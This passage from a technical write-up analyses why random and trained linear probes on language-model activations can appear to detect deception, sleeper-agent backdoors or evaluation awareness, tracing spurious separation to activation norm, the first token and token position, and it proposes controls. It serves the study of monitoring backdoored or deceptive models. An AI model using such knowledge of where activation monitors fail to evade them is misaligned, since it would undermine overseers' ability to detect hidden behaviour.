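We can also apply this reasoning in reverse, using the best AUROC among Anthropic's 1,000 random directions, 0.953, to roughly estimate how a typical one scored.

An AUROC of 0.953 equals Φ(1.67), so d′ for the best direction was 1.67 × √2, or about 2.37. If d′ has a Gaussian distribution across random directions, its standard deviation is the square root of the separation ratio. The largest of 1,000 Gaussian draws is usually about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation was about 2.37/3.2 = 0.74 and the ratio was about 0.74² = 0.55. If Anthropic also counted directions with the opposite sign, the largest draw would be about 3.4 standard deviations from the mean and the ratio would be 0.49. Either way, the ratio is near 0.5, and a typical random direction would have had a folded AUROC of about 0.64.

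The result is consistent with most random directions being poor detectors, as Anthropic found, but still doing visibly better than chance once their signs are corrected. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single extreme draw and ignores that Anthropic reported the worse of two comparisons for each detector. It also assumes similar noise along all directions. If one or two dimensions held most of the noise, a few random directions would happen to avoid them and score very well, so a best score of 0.953 could come from a much lower ratio.

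### Noël's check of the formula

Noël derived the same formula to explain why content-free directions scored well on a set of 400 prompts, some from a test and some from real users. The measured separation ratios predicted an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer. The observed average was 0.599. (These must be folded values, since signed ones would average 0.5.)

A prediction of 0.570 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.06, which is about 16 times the ratio in the example with noise in all 4,096 dimensions. Noël compares the measured ratios with 1/d, the ratio expected if all dimensions were equally noisy and the class means were one standard deviation apart. The measured ratios were two to three orders of magnitude higher, so the class difference was large enough relative to the total noise for random directions to pick it up.

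Noël nevertheless calls the formula an order-of-magnitude account rather than a quantitative model, because it fails to predict the differences between models. The ratio varied by a factor of 8.2 across models. If the ratios were centred on 0.06, the formula would predict AUROCs from about 0.54 to 0.62, but all the observed AUROCs were between 0.593 and 0.605.

Noël offers two possible reasons. One is that the multiple-choice questions from the test and the free-form requests from users probably have different covariances. The other is that the total variance at one layer may not represent the layers that a best-layer rule selects. Unequal covariances alone would matter little if Σ is the average of the two. The choice of layer matters more for scores from the best layer than for the single-layer average of 0.599.

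Concentrated noise could also explain why the observed AUROC of 0.599 exceeds the predicted 0.570. That prediction inserts a typical d′ into Φ. Averaging over directions instead lowers it to about 0.56 if many dimensions share the noise. If a single dimension holds all the noise and the classes differ along another, the same ratio of 0.06 gives an average of about 0.63, because many random directions largely miss the noisy dimension. The observed value lies between these two averages. Differences in concentration could also weaken the relationship between ratio and AUROC across models, though Noël did not test this.

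## How a difference in activation norm enters the score

Suppose the activations of deceptive texts have norms 10% larger than those of honest texts and differ in no other way. A random direction can still separate the two classes if the activations all point roughly the same way, because increasing the norms of one class then moves its mean far relative to the scatter around it. If the activations point in unrelated directions, the mean hardly moves.

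### One scale per class

To put numbers on this, we write each activation as

h = s(m + ε)

where m is the shared mean, ε is noise that varies from text to text and averages zero, and s is a scale that depends only on the class. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of ε. Since m and ε behave identically in both classes, nothing in this model represents a concept.

The two class means are both multiples of m, and they differ by Δs · m, where Δs is the difference between the scales. The total within-class variance is s² tr(Σ). The separation ratio, which determines how well random directions do, is therefore about

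(Δs/s)² · |m|²/tr(Σ)

For a 10% difference in norm, the first factor is 0.01. The second factor depends on how similar the activations are. The noise in two different texts is unrelated, so on average it adds nothing to the dot product of their activations, but it does add to their lengths. The cosine similarity c of two activations is then about |m|²/(|m|² + tr(Σ)), which rearranges to

|m|²/tr(Σ) = c/(1 − c)

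If c is 0.5, this factor is 1, the separation ratio is 0.01, and a typical random direction has an AUROC of about 0.53. If c is 0.99, the factor is 99, the ratio is 0.99, and the AUROC is about 0.76.

The mean cosine between activations varies widely across models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports a mean cosine between random pairs of 0.549 for BERT-base, 0.954 for RoBERTa-base and 0.996 for GPT-2. At GPT-2's value, a 10% norm difference would give a typical random direction an AUROC of 0.87. The mean cosine was only about 0.02 for several models built to compare sentences, and there the same norm difference would have no visible effect on the AUROC. High cosines also occur in newer models. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports values above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several members of the Qwen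 family.

When activations are this similar, a small norm difference has a large effect on the separation ratio. The ratio of about 0.06 behind Noël's prediction would require a 24% norm difference at a cosine of 0.5, but only 2.5% at 0.99.

In this model, the difference-of-means direction is the shared mean scaled to length one. This suggests an easy check on a fitted probe, which is to compute the cosine between its direction and the average activation. If the cosine is high, the probe may mostly be measuring activation length.

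### When norms also vary within a class

So far, every text in a class has had the same scale. Suppose instead that the scale varies within each class with a relative standard deviation v. The gap between the class means stays the same, but the variation in s now adds noise along m. Writing R for |m|²/tr(Σ), a typical random direction has

d′² ≈ (Δs/s)² R / (v²R + 1 + v²)

d′ can't exceed (Δs/s)/v, the standardised gap between the scales, however large R becomes. The table gives the AUROC of a typical random direction when the classes' norms differ by 10%.

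| Cosine between activations | No variation within a class | 8% variation | 53% variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.996 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Norm-only baseline | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

The values of 8% and 53% are realistic. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured the activation norm at the last prompt token, three quarters of the way through seven models. Averaged over ten collections of text, its relative standard deviation was between 6.0% and 8.8% in six Llama and Qwen models and 52.7% in Gemma-2-9B. A norm difference that matters in a Llama model could therefore be hidden by the larger variation in a Gemma model.

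The last row of the table is a ceiling for a simple reason. The score along a direction u is s(u · m + u · ε), and the class affects only s. The score is thus a blurred reading of s, and blurring can't make the classes easier to tell apart. The activation norm is s times the length of m + ε, which hardly varies if many dimensions share the noise, so the norm is an almost unblurred reading of s. If a norm-only baseline is at chance, a difference in scale can't be what lets random directions succeed. (The argument is weaker if a few dimensions hold most of the noise, because the norm itself is then blurred.)

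Anthropic's best random direction scored 0.953 on the sleeper agent. If a difference in activation norm had produced that score, the norm alone would have separated the dangerous prompts from the rest about as well or better. Anthropic could have checked this by computing one norm per prompt.

### Without a shared mean

A norm-only baseline well above chance doesn't show that random directions succeed because of norm. If there is no shared mean (m = 0) and the noise is symmetric, scores along any direction centre on zero in both classes, and the class with the larger scale only has more spread-out scores. A random text from one class is then equally likely to score above or below a random text from the other, so the AUROC is 0.5 in every direction, even though the norm might separate the classes perfectly.

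If a study fits a threshold and reports accuracy, a difference in norm between the classes can raise a random direction's accuracy above 50% even when its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Suppose the scores are Gaussian with mean 0 in both classes, and a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 2 in the other. Assigning every score above 1.36 to the wider class gives 58% accuracy, because high scores come mostly from that class. Adding a second threshold at −1.36 raises accuracy to 66%.

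### Where the shared mean comes from

One source of differences in norm is massive activations, the very large values that appear in a few dimensions of certain tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they form. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks (two per layer), the fourth block adds them and the 62nd cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. The blocks in between typically contribute values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to those dimensions, so the large values persist.

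A single such dimension can make activations look nearly identical. Suppose one dimension has the value 1,000 in every text, while each of the other 4,095 has mean zero and variance 1. Then |m|² is 1,000,000 and tr(Σ) is 4,095, which gives a cosine of 0.996, the same as GPT-2's. Nearly all the content that distinguishes the texts would be in the other dimensions, but changing the large dimension by a few percent would shift every random direction's score.

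Massive activations occur almost exclusively at the first token, whose norm is very large, and at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. An analyst who reads activations at the last token can therefore pick them up when that token is a full stop, even after dropping the first token. Their values also stay in almost the same proportions from token to token, so they add nearly the same direction each time.

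Massive activations can't be the whole explanation, because they affect few tokens, whereas *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) found that most tokens' activations lie on the same side along the mean direction. This was already true in the first layer early in training and became especially pronounced in a deep layer later. Static word vectors have a shared mean too. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that Mu and Viswanath found one in 2018, along with a few dominant components that tracked word frequency rather than meaning.

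The size of the shared mean depends on details of the architecture. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that normalising each block's output as well as its input reduced the largest activation value from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved predictions. McClendon and colleagues cite earlier work in which massive activations did not form when the attention blocks had explicit bias parameters. An analyst therefore needs to measure the cosine between unrelated texts in the model and layer under study, since a value from another model is weak evidence.

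### Where norm differences come from

Norms grow with depth, but this doesn't separate two classes read at the same layer. Token type can separate them if they tend to end in different kinds of token. For example, a class that ends in full stops may have massive activations at the last token while a class that ends in ordinary words does not. Word frequency can also matter. *Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) reviews evidence that the norms of many word embeddings correlate with frequency and that, in one popular set, common function words lie closer to the origin than content words.

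Subject matter and style also affect the norm. In Llama-3.1-8B, Aparin and Gaintseva found that the norm at the last prompt token varied by about 5% among biomedical questions and 13% among news articles. When they pooled all prompt tokens, the variation rose to between 100% and 479%, depending on the model, because norms differ greatly between positions. The norms of generated tokens varied much less, by 11% to 21% in the six instruction-tuned models. A probe on a model's own replies should therefore be less affected by norm differences than one that pools prompt tokens.

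### The scale that normalisation removes

In most current models, the rescaling before each block is RMSNorm, which Sun and colleagues write as

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h/‖h‖

In practice, the model also multiplies each dimension by a learned constant. The scale s cancels in this formula but stays in a probe's dot product.

RMSNorm also limits massive activations. With d = 4,096, even an entry in the thousands becomes at most 64 before the learned constants are applied. A random direction applied to raw activations therefore gives the dimensions with massive activations much more weight than the model's next block does.

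The length still has some influence, because each later block adds its output to the unnormalised activation, and the same output turns a longer activation less. For example, adding (0, 1) turns an activation of (10, 0) by 5.7 degrees, but turns an activation of (20, 0) by only 2.9 degrees.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, measured how much activation length matters in Pythia-410M. They either rescaled or rotated activations in layers 8 to 15, moving them by the same Euclidean distance in both cases. At a distance of 5, which is 20–30% of a typical norm in these layers, rescaling lowered the model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9%. Rotation did more damage to next-word prediction, raising the loss by 3.76, compared with 0.70 for rescaling. Pythia uses LayerNorm,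 and the pattern was different in models with RMSNorm.

Aparin and Gaintseva also found that norm had an effect when they steered models by turning activations strongly toward a concept. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose to 152 times its normal value when the activations kept their original norm, but to only 84 times when they were 20% longer and pointed the same way. The model may therefore use a norm difference between two classes, so we can't assume that every such difference is an artefact. But a norm difference alone is not evidence that the model represents deception.

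### Scaling to unit length

The most direct control is to divide each activation by its norm before taking the dot product. In the scale model, this removes s completely, because s(m + ε) becomes (m + ε)/‖m + ε‖. Random directions should then fall to an AUROC of 0.5. If they don't, something other than scale separates the classes.

Unit scaling does not remove changes of angle, including those with the same cause as the change in norm. For example, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) at unit length. If a massive activation increases only the first entry, giving (7.5, 4), the result at unit length is about (0.88, 0.47), so the two activations still differ. Finding the same AUROC before and after unit scaling therefore rules out an effect of a common scale factor, but not an effect of massive activations.

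Scaling activations to unit norm can create a separation between classes that the raw activations lack. Suppose both classes have the same mean, but the noise in one has twice the standard deviation. If the noise is symmetric, every random direction has an AUROC of 0.5 on raw activations. Dividing by the norm shrinks the noisier activations more, including their component along the shared mean, so the class means move apart. If the typical cosine between two activations in the less noisy class is 0.5, a typical random direction now has an AUROC of about 0.59. Random-direction scores are therefore worth reporting on both raw and scaled activations.

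### Subtracting the mean

Subtracting the average activation of all texts from each text's activation has no effect on a probe's AUROC. It shifts every score along w by the same amount, w · (average activation), so the order of the texts stays the same. The class means still differ by Δs · m.

Subtracting the mean and then scaling to unit length doesn't help much either, because the subtraction turns a difference in length into a difference in angle. Suppose the cosine is 0.99, the scales are 0.95 and 1.05, and tr(Σ) is 1, so |m| is about 10. Subtracting the mean leaves −0.05m plus noise in one class and +0.05m plus noise in the other. These vectors all have a length of about 1.1, so scaling them to unit length changes almost nothing, and a typical random direction still has an AUROC of 0.76. Scaling before subtracting avoids the problem.

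Subtracting each class's mean would remove the difference, but it needs labels and would also remove any difference due to the concept. Deleting the component along m from every activation is more selective, and Mu and Viswanath did the same with the top components of word vectors. In the scale model, the classes can then differ only in spread, so every direction has an AUROC of 0.5. The deletion also removes any information about the concept that lies along m.

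### Replacing the norm with a random one

Klubička and Kelleher replaced each vector's norm with a random value between the smallest and largest norms in their data, leaving its direction unchanged. They also did the reverse, keeping each vector's norm and randomizing its direction, so that only the norm could carry information. If a classifier does better than chance on these vectors but drops to chance when the norm is also randomized, the norm must carry information.

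They tried this on ten tasks with averaged word vectors from two older models, GloVe and BERT. For each condition, they trained a small neural network 50 times and reported the average AUROC. Randomising the norms lowered the score by at most about 0.01. When only the original norms were left, scores fell to chance on most tasks but stayed above it on a few. GloVe's norms carried some information about sentence length (0.548), and BERT's carried some about whether two neighbouring words had been swapped (0.556). BERT's full vectors scored 0.938 on the swapped-word task.

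These figures probably understate how much information the norm contains, because the network had to recover the norm from hundreds of random numbers. BERT's norms correlated at −0.32 with the label in the swapped-word task. If the classes are the same size and the norms are Gaussian, a classifier given the norm directly would have an AUROC of about 0.69. A norm-only baseline should therefore take the norm itself as its input.

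Another of their tasks was to detect sentences in which a noun or verb had been replaced with a different one. The full BERT vectors scored 0.640 both before and after their norms were randomised. The correlation between norm and label implies that the norm alone would score about 0.63. The norm and the direction evidently carried much of the same information, so a probe can work without the norm even when the norm is informative.

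Klubička and Kelleher preferred random norms to unit length because equalising one kind of norm leaves information in others, such as the sum of the absolute entries. This matters little for a linear probe, because vectors with equal Euclidean norms differ only in angle, and randomising the norm leaves those differences too. Random norms also add noise to the scores, and Klubička and Kelleher attribute the small drops they saw with GloVe to this noise.

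### What the controls found in newer models

Aparin and Gaintseva ran the norm-only and unit-length controls on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used two sentiment datasets, along with datasets about truthfulness and toxicity. For each model and dataset, they trained one linear probe on raw activations, one on unit-length activations and one on the norm alone.

Probe accuracy never differed by more than 0.9 percentage points between raw and unit-length activations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, accuracy on truthfulness was 81.6% with raw activations and 81.1% with unit-length ones. Norm-only probes averaged 52% accuracy across the 28 combinations, ranging from 45% to 58%. Even Gemma, whose norms vary widely, showed no clear norm effect.

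This is good evidence that these four probes don't depend on norm. The study didn't score random directions, but its norm-only accuracies also limit how much norm could help them. The highest, 57.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on truthfulness, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61 if the norms are Gaussian with equal spread, so norm could raise a random direction's AUROC no higher than that. The result may not hold for deception or evaluation awareness, where the contrast classes often differ more in format.

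Norm matters more for a probe that combines layers, because activation norm changes with depth. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, projected the activation at each prompt's last token onto a separate "harm" direction at every layer and trained a small classifier on seven features of the resulting curve. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false detections. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average F1 was 85.1 when only the directions were scaled to length one and 86.3 when the activations were too.

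Their random-direction control is more informative. The classifier still reached 77.2 on the same model when random directions replaced the harm directions, while guessing would give about 50 on balanced classes. The activations had unit length, so norm can't explain this. The classifier did learn from labelled examples and used all the layers, so it had far more freedom than a single random direction has. But harmful and harmless prompts differed enough in angle, whether because of harm itself, topic or format, for the classifier to separate them using random directions.

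*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used a software library that applies the final RMSNorm to the last layer's activations before storing them, and their mean norm drops from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28. This normalization removes any common scale factor, yet random directions still scored from 0.09 to 0.91 at layer 28, so a simple difference in scale can't explain that range. Comparing the last layer with earlier ones also mixes activations from before and after the final RMSNorm.

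Norm was the strongest separator in an experiment on hallucination, models' tendency to produce unfounded text. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) gave GPT-2 small 15 prompts of each of three kinds. Some offered almost no context ("It is"), some were ambiguous ("She picked up the bat and"), and some combined technical terms that the model had almost certainly never encountered together. The model continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun averaged the last-layer measurements for each prompt. Korun repeated the procedure 20 times.

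The unfamiliar technical prompts had the lowest average norm in 19 of the 20 runs. Their average was 237.3, compared with 245.8 for the prompts with little context and 243.6 for the ambiguous ones. The difference from the prompts with little context was statistically significant in only four runs, because 15 prompts per group are too few for an effect of this size. For two measures based on angle, no comparison was significant in more than three runs. Treating every token as an independent observation would have made the results look 4 to 16 times as reliable as they were.

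Korun's median effect size corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64 for the norm alone. Together with a norm difference of 3.5%, this implies that norms varied by about 7% within each group. If activations from different prompts had a cosine of 0.99, a typical random direction would then have a modest AUROC of about 0.58, even if it carried no information about hallucination.

Korun interprets the lower norm as reduced confidence inside the model, but acknowledges that the technical prompts also contained rare or invented words. At the input, the fixed vectors that GPT-2 looks up for each generated token had higher norms after the technical prompts (3.22 compared with 3.11), which Korun attributes to rarer words. By the last layer, norms were lower after the technical prompts, so the larger norms of rare words don't simply persist through the model. A control group of prompts with equally rare words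 in familiar combinations would help to separate the effect of reduced confidence from that of rare words.

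## How token position enters the score

Activations differ systematically between token positions, so two classes can separate because the analyst read their activations at different positions or averaged them over different numbers of tokens. The largest difference is between the first token and all the others.

### The first token

Llama and Mistral models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every text. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured its activation norm in Llama-3.2-3B. The norm was 1.1 at the input, 20 after the first layer, about 593 through the middle layers and 248 after the last. The middle-layer norm was around 14 times that of a typical later token. Mistral-7B had a smaller BOS norm, about 265 in the middle layers, but a similar ratio.

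The BOS token's activation norm was exactly the same in eight different prompts. The model computes each activation only from the current token and earlier ones, and nothing comes before the BOS token, so its activation can't depend on the text. A probe applied only to the BOS token would give every text the same score.

Each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens available to it, and many heads put most of that weight on the BOS token at the start, whatever the text is about. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Ruscio and colleagues tried to predict which of four topics a text was about from the activations at the positions with the most attention, and did no better than chance. The sink seems to receive weight that isn't useful elsewhere.

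Both the BOS token and the first position contribute to attention sinks. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the BOS token to the ninth position in Llama-3.2-1B, one head still gave it 92% of its attention on average, but the token now in the first position got up to 59%. They emphasise the token over the position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the BOS token to the 16th position, found sinks at both positions, and concluded that the first position has an effect of its own. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) supports this by pointing out that models without a BOS token also have a sink at the first position.

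In a model without a BOS token, the first token of the text is the sink. Ruscio and colleagues varied that token in Qwen-2.5-3B and measured the output of individual attention heads 64 tokens later. For one head, the choice of first token explained 91% of the variation along the output's main component. If honest texts tend to start with one word and deceptive texts with another, that difference could affect activations far into the text. Starting every text with the same token prevents this.

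The first token's norm depends on the model. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports the largest ratio at any layer between the first token's norm and that of the other tokens for 16 models. It was 310 in Llama-3.1-8B, 203 in Mistral-7B and 11 in Gemma-3-12B, but only 3 to 6 in the Qwen3.5 models and 1.5 to 2.7 in the OLMo-2 models. The ratio peaks at layer 2 in the Llama and Mistral models. It is probably much lower in later layers because the other tokens' norms grow with depth while the first token's stays almost constant.

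### How averaging turns length into a shift

Suppose an analyst mean-pools the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at a middle layer. If b is the BOS activation and r is the average over the other n − 1 tokens, the pooled activation is

b/n + (1 − 1/n) r

The first term has length 593/n and points the same way in every text. At n = 20 its length is about 30, and at n = 100 it is about 6. If the deceptive texts have 20 tokens and the honest ones have 100, the class means differ by about 24 along b, even if r has the same average in both classes. (The factor in front of r changes too, but this moves the means by less than 2.)

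How well random directions score then depends on how much the pooled activations vary within a class. The other tokens have a norm of about 593/14 = 42, so their average can't be much longer than 42, and the total within-class variance can't be much larger than 42². The table starts from this approximate maximum.

| Square root of total within-class variance | Separation ratio | AUROC of a typical random direction |
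|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 0.95 |

The last row is realistic. If r typically has a norm of 30 and a cosine of 0.9 between texts, the square root of its total variance is 9.5. In that row, about seven in eight random directions have a folded AUROC above 0.6, although the classes differ only in text length. Variation in text length within each class would lower these figures, and we can't expect a random direction to separate the classes better than a token count does.

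The effect occurs mostly in short texts, because 1/n changes little once n is large. Lengths of 200 and 280 tokens also differ by 80, but the shift is only 0.8, and the AUROC of a typical random direction in the last row would fall to 0.52.

The shift also varies by layer. Because the BOS norm is largest in the middle layers, random directions on mean-pooled activations could score best there. This could mislead an analyst who expects an abstract concept to appear in those layers.

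Dropping the BOS token before averaging leaves only r. If the remaining tokens are alike on average, r has the same mean at every length and the shift disappears. Averages over longer texts still vary less, so the two classes' scores can differ in spread, but the AUROC stays at 0.5 if both sets of scores are spread symmetrically around that mean.

Scaling the pooled activation to unit length does not remove the BOS token's effect, because the BOS term has already changed the activation's direction. Scaling each token's activation to unit length before averaging works better, since the BOS token then counts no more than any other token. The BOS share of the mean still depends on the number of tokens, but the resulting shift in the score between 20 and 100 tokens is at most 0.08.

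Gahtan and colleagues show how much a pooled measurement can depend on the first token. They estimated how many distinct states a model passes through from layer to layer, using mean-pooled activations from 10,000 passages, and compared the result with a theoretical reference. Llama-3.1-8B was 24% below the reference with ordinary pooling, and 41% below it when they either scaled each token before averaging or used only the second token. Gemma-3-12B went from 17% above the reference to 34% below it with token scaling. In OLMo-2-7B, where the first token's norm is at most 1.5 times that of the others, scaling changed the result by only 0.1 percentage points. A mean-pooled probe uses the same kind of average, although these results aren't probe scores.

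Dropping the first token isn't always enough. Delisle and Tan's results for Qwen-2.5-7B imply that other tokens can also have massive activations. If a tokenizer and a chat template each add a BOS token, the analyst should drop both.

### Positions further into the text

Aparin and Gaintseva also measured how activation norms vary by position. Norms differ most between texts at the very start of the prompt, and in most models they settle after the first few tokens. When the statistic covers all positions up to some point, the early tokens dominate it at first, and their influence shrinks as later tokens are included.

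The first token alone could account for most of the variation in norm over all prompt tokens in some models. If the first token in a 100-token prompt has 14 times the norm of each of the other 99, the relative standard deviation is 114%. Aparin and Gaintseva measured 126% to 150% in the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The first token would need about 94 times the norm of the others to produce Qwen2.5-7B's 479% by itself.

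Position also has subtler effects. Most current models use rotary position embeddings, which by design give attention only the distance between two tokens. Ruscio and colleagues found that absolute position still has an influence, partly because a token near the start has fewer earlier tokens to spread its attention over, and partly because the activations themselves vary with position.

Ruscio and colleagues measured how much of the variation in attention is explained by absolute position, beyond what the distance between tokens explains. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was 30% for the first five tokens, 8% for the next seven, 3% for the 13 after that, and less than 2% for later tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was about as large on random tokens as on ordinary text, so it doesn't depend on what the text is about.

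Based on these figures, an analyst with long enough texts could leave out about the first 25 tokens, but this is only a rough guide because the figures describe attention, not probe scores. Deleting a "position direction" from the activations is less promising. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the direction that best predicted position in Llama-3.2-1B, the average effect on attention fell by only 3%.

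### The length of a reply that doesn't exist yet

Activations also contain information about how much text is still to come. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues trained linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict the length of a reply from the activation at the last token of the prompt. On ordinary questions, the probes' average error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the error from always guessing the median length.

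On grade-school maths problems, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. A regression on the prompt's length and word frequencies was off by 50.5, about half the probe's improvement over the median. Some of the information the probe used was therefore available from the prompt's surface features.

The predictions became more accurate during the reply. A probe applied to every token of the reply had an average error of 37 tokens, compared with 44 for counting down from the estimate at the end of the prompt and 70 for guessing the median. A separate run with shuffled labels had an error of about 67, so the probe's flexibility doesn't explain its accuracy.

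The probe's estimate of remaining length can also rise partway through a reply. At 55 places where Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", it rose by 73 tokens on average, compared with a decrease of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. The model may have represented a longer remaining reply at those points, but the probe could also have learned to associate the word itself with long replies. Adding the probe's direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations made its replies longer, which is better evidence that the model uses this information.

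Reply length can confound probes on a model's own replies. If deceptive replies tend to be longer than honest ones, activations at the last prompt token may already differ because the model is about to write more, even when all prompts have the same length and end in the same token. Within the replies, the 50th token has 10 tokens after it in a 60-token reply and 250 in a 300-token reply. At the final token, both replies have no tokens left, but their distances from the start differ. When replies differ in length, no single reading position can match them on both distance from the start and distance from the end.

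It isn't clear how much this helps random directions. Merzouk and colleagues trained their probes with labels, on activations from all layers at once, and a trained probe can use a difference far too small for random directions to detect. An analyst could check by splitting only honest texts into those with long and short replies and measuring how well random directions separate the two groups.

### What the final token contributes

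When only the last token is read, each score comes from one activation, and much of that activation can depend on which token is last. If the two classes end in different tokens, for example because only one ends with a chat template's closing marker, their last-token activations may differ by a large and nearly constant vector. Most random directions would then separate the classes, and a trained probe would separate them almost perfectly.

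Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell true statements from false ones in two formats with different final tokens. The first format was the statement alone, ending in a full stop. The second put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, so the final token was a colon. For simple facts, the truth directions from the two formats were almost orthogonal in many layers.

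The cue word "Answer" at the end of the prompt affected the truth direction much more than the colon after it or the question before it. Replacing the colon with a full stop hardly changed the direction, especially in the later layers, and left it just as different from the direction for bare statements. Removing "Answer" but keeping the question made the direction very similar to the one for bare statements.

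Tests with two other prompts support the same conclusion. These prompts kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with either the nonsensical "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence.", keeping the number of tokens the same. Even without a question about truth, the resulting directions had a low cosine with those for bare statements in most layers. The directions differed even more when the question was included, so it did have some effect.

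In each of these experiments, the true and false statements ended in the same token, so the token's contribution was the same for both classes and couldn't separate them. The results therefore don't show that contrast classes can safely end in different punctuation. Suppose a full stop adds a vector p to the activation, a colon adds q, and truth adds t in either case. The truth direction is then t in both formats. But if all true statements ended in a colon and all false ones in a full stop, the difference between class means would be t + q − p, and q − p could be much larger than t.

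Fabien Roger's experiments with untrained CCS probes in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* also tested adding the same suffix to every text, so that the answer was no longer the last thing the model read. On GPT-J's last layer, adding a full stop made no difference, but "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate on some datasets. Reading the activation eight layers earlier gave better results with these suffixes. UnifiedQA, the model trained to answer questions, was unaffected at either layer.

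Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J's last layer mainly keeps information that helps predict the next token. An answer's truth may be relevant to that prediction directly after the answer, but other things matter more after "Mark for this question:". Logistic regression with labels was as accurate as before, however, so the last layer still contained information about truth. The difference is probably because truth no longer accounted for much of the variation, which affects a trained probe less. If so, random directions should also do worse, but Roger didn't report how untrained probes performed with the suffixes.

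The best reading position can also depend on the probe and the dataset. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used ten probes to predict whether a model would emit a certain marker. The best one had a median AUROC of 0.661 just before the model began reasoning and 0.609 at the start of the reasoning, where a different probe did slightly better. On two of the four datasets, scores fell to near chance deeper into the reasoning. On another, one probe reached 0.86 a few tokens into the response. As with layers, an analyst who picks the best of several positions for a probe has to do the same for random directions.

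### Controls for position

The easiest control is to report results with and without the first token in the averages. If random directions separate the classes only when the first token is included, the separation comes from length. This check is useful even for models without a BOS token.

When activations are read at the last token, both classes should end in the same token. An analyst can read at a template marker that follows every text, or add the same short suffix to all of them. Roger's results are a reason to check several layers if the suffix is more than a full stop. The results of Poulis and colleagues are a reason not to compare directions from texts with different endings. Even with a shared suffix, the last token is the same distance from the start of each text only if the texts are equally long.

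Repeating the analysis with a second pooling rule helps locate a problem. If random directions score high only under mean pooling, that suggests an effect of the first token or of text length. High scores only at the last token suggest that the endings differ. A trained probe should score similarly under both rules if it detects a concept that the whole text expresses. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), probes for movie-review sentiment were 90.3% accurate at a late token and 87.4% with mean pooling. The paper attributes the small drop to early tokens, whose activations reflect less of the text.

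The analyst should refit the direction under the second rule. Sadeghi and Becker do this for mean pooling, and they point out that tokens in the middle of a text have their own class means and spread. A direction may do badly on averaged activations simply because it was fitted at the last token.

The second rule adds nothing for contrast pairs that differ only in their final token, such as the same claim followed by "Yes" or "No". All earlier activations are identical within a pair, so they cancel when the analyst subtracts one text's activations from the other's. The mean-pooled difference is then the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirmed this on 5,030 true and false statements. The two differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.99999, and the ratio of their norms matched the token count almost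 exactly.

Mean pooling therefore gives short claims larger differences than long ones, a difference in scale unrelated to truth. Switching to the final token raised the difference-of-means probe's AUROC by 0.022 and reduced the share of claims it labeled true from 0.66 to 0.55. A control with permuted labels, which should average 0.5, moved from 0.474 to 0.498. The effects are modest, but reading the final token avoids them without any drawback.

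The last control is a position-only baseline, a classifier whose only inputs are the token's distances from the start and end of the text. As with the norm-only baseline, a score at chance rules out position as the reason random directions succeed, but a good score shows only that position could be the reason. When only the last token is used, its distance from the start is the text's length.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compared a position-only baseline with activation probes that identify what a model is doing at each step of its reasoning, such as extracting information or giving the final answer. Position alone was informative, especially for these two operations, which tend to come at predictable points. But the activation probe did better for every operation in all three models. The paper also divided the reasoning into five bands by position and tested the same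 probe separately within each, where position varies little. It concluded that position helps predict some operations but doesn't fully explain the probe's results.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil and Belkhiter (2026) used probes to look for the step where a model's reasoning went wrong. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, no single probe located that step more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the reasoning. At 4 billion parameters, even a probe trained to predict the failing step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Without this baseline, the probes could have appeared to detect the error.

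## How prompt length and format enter the score

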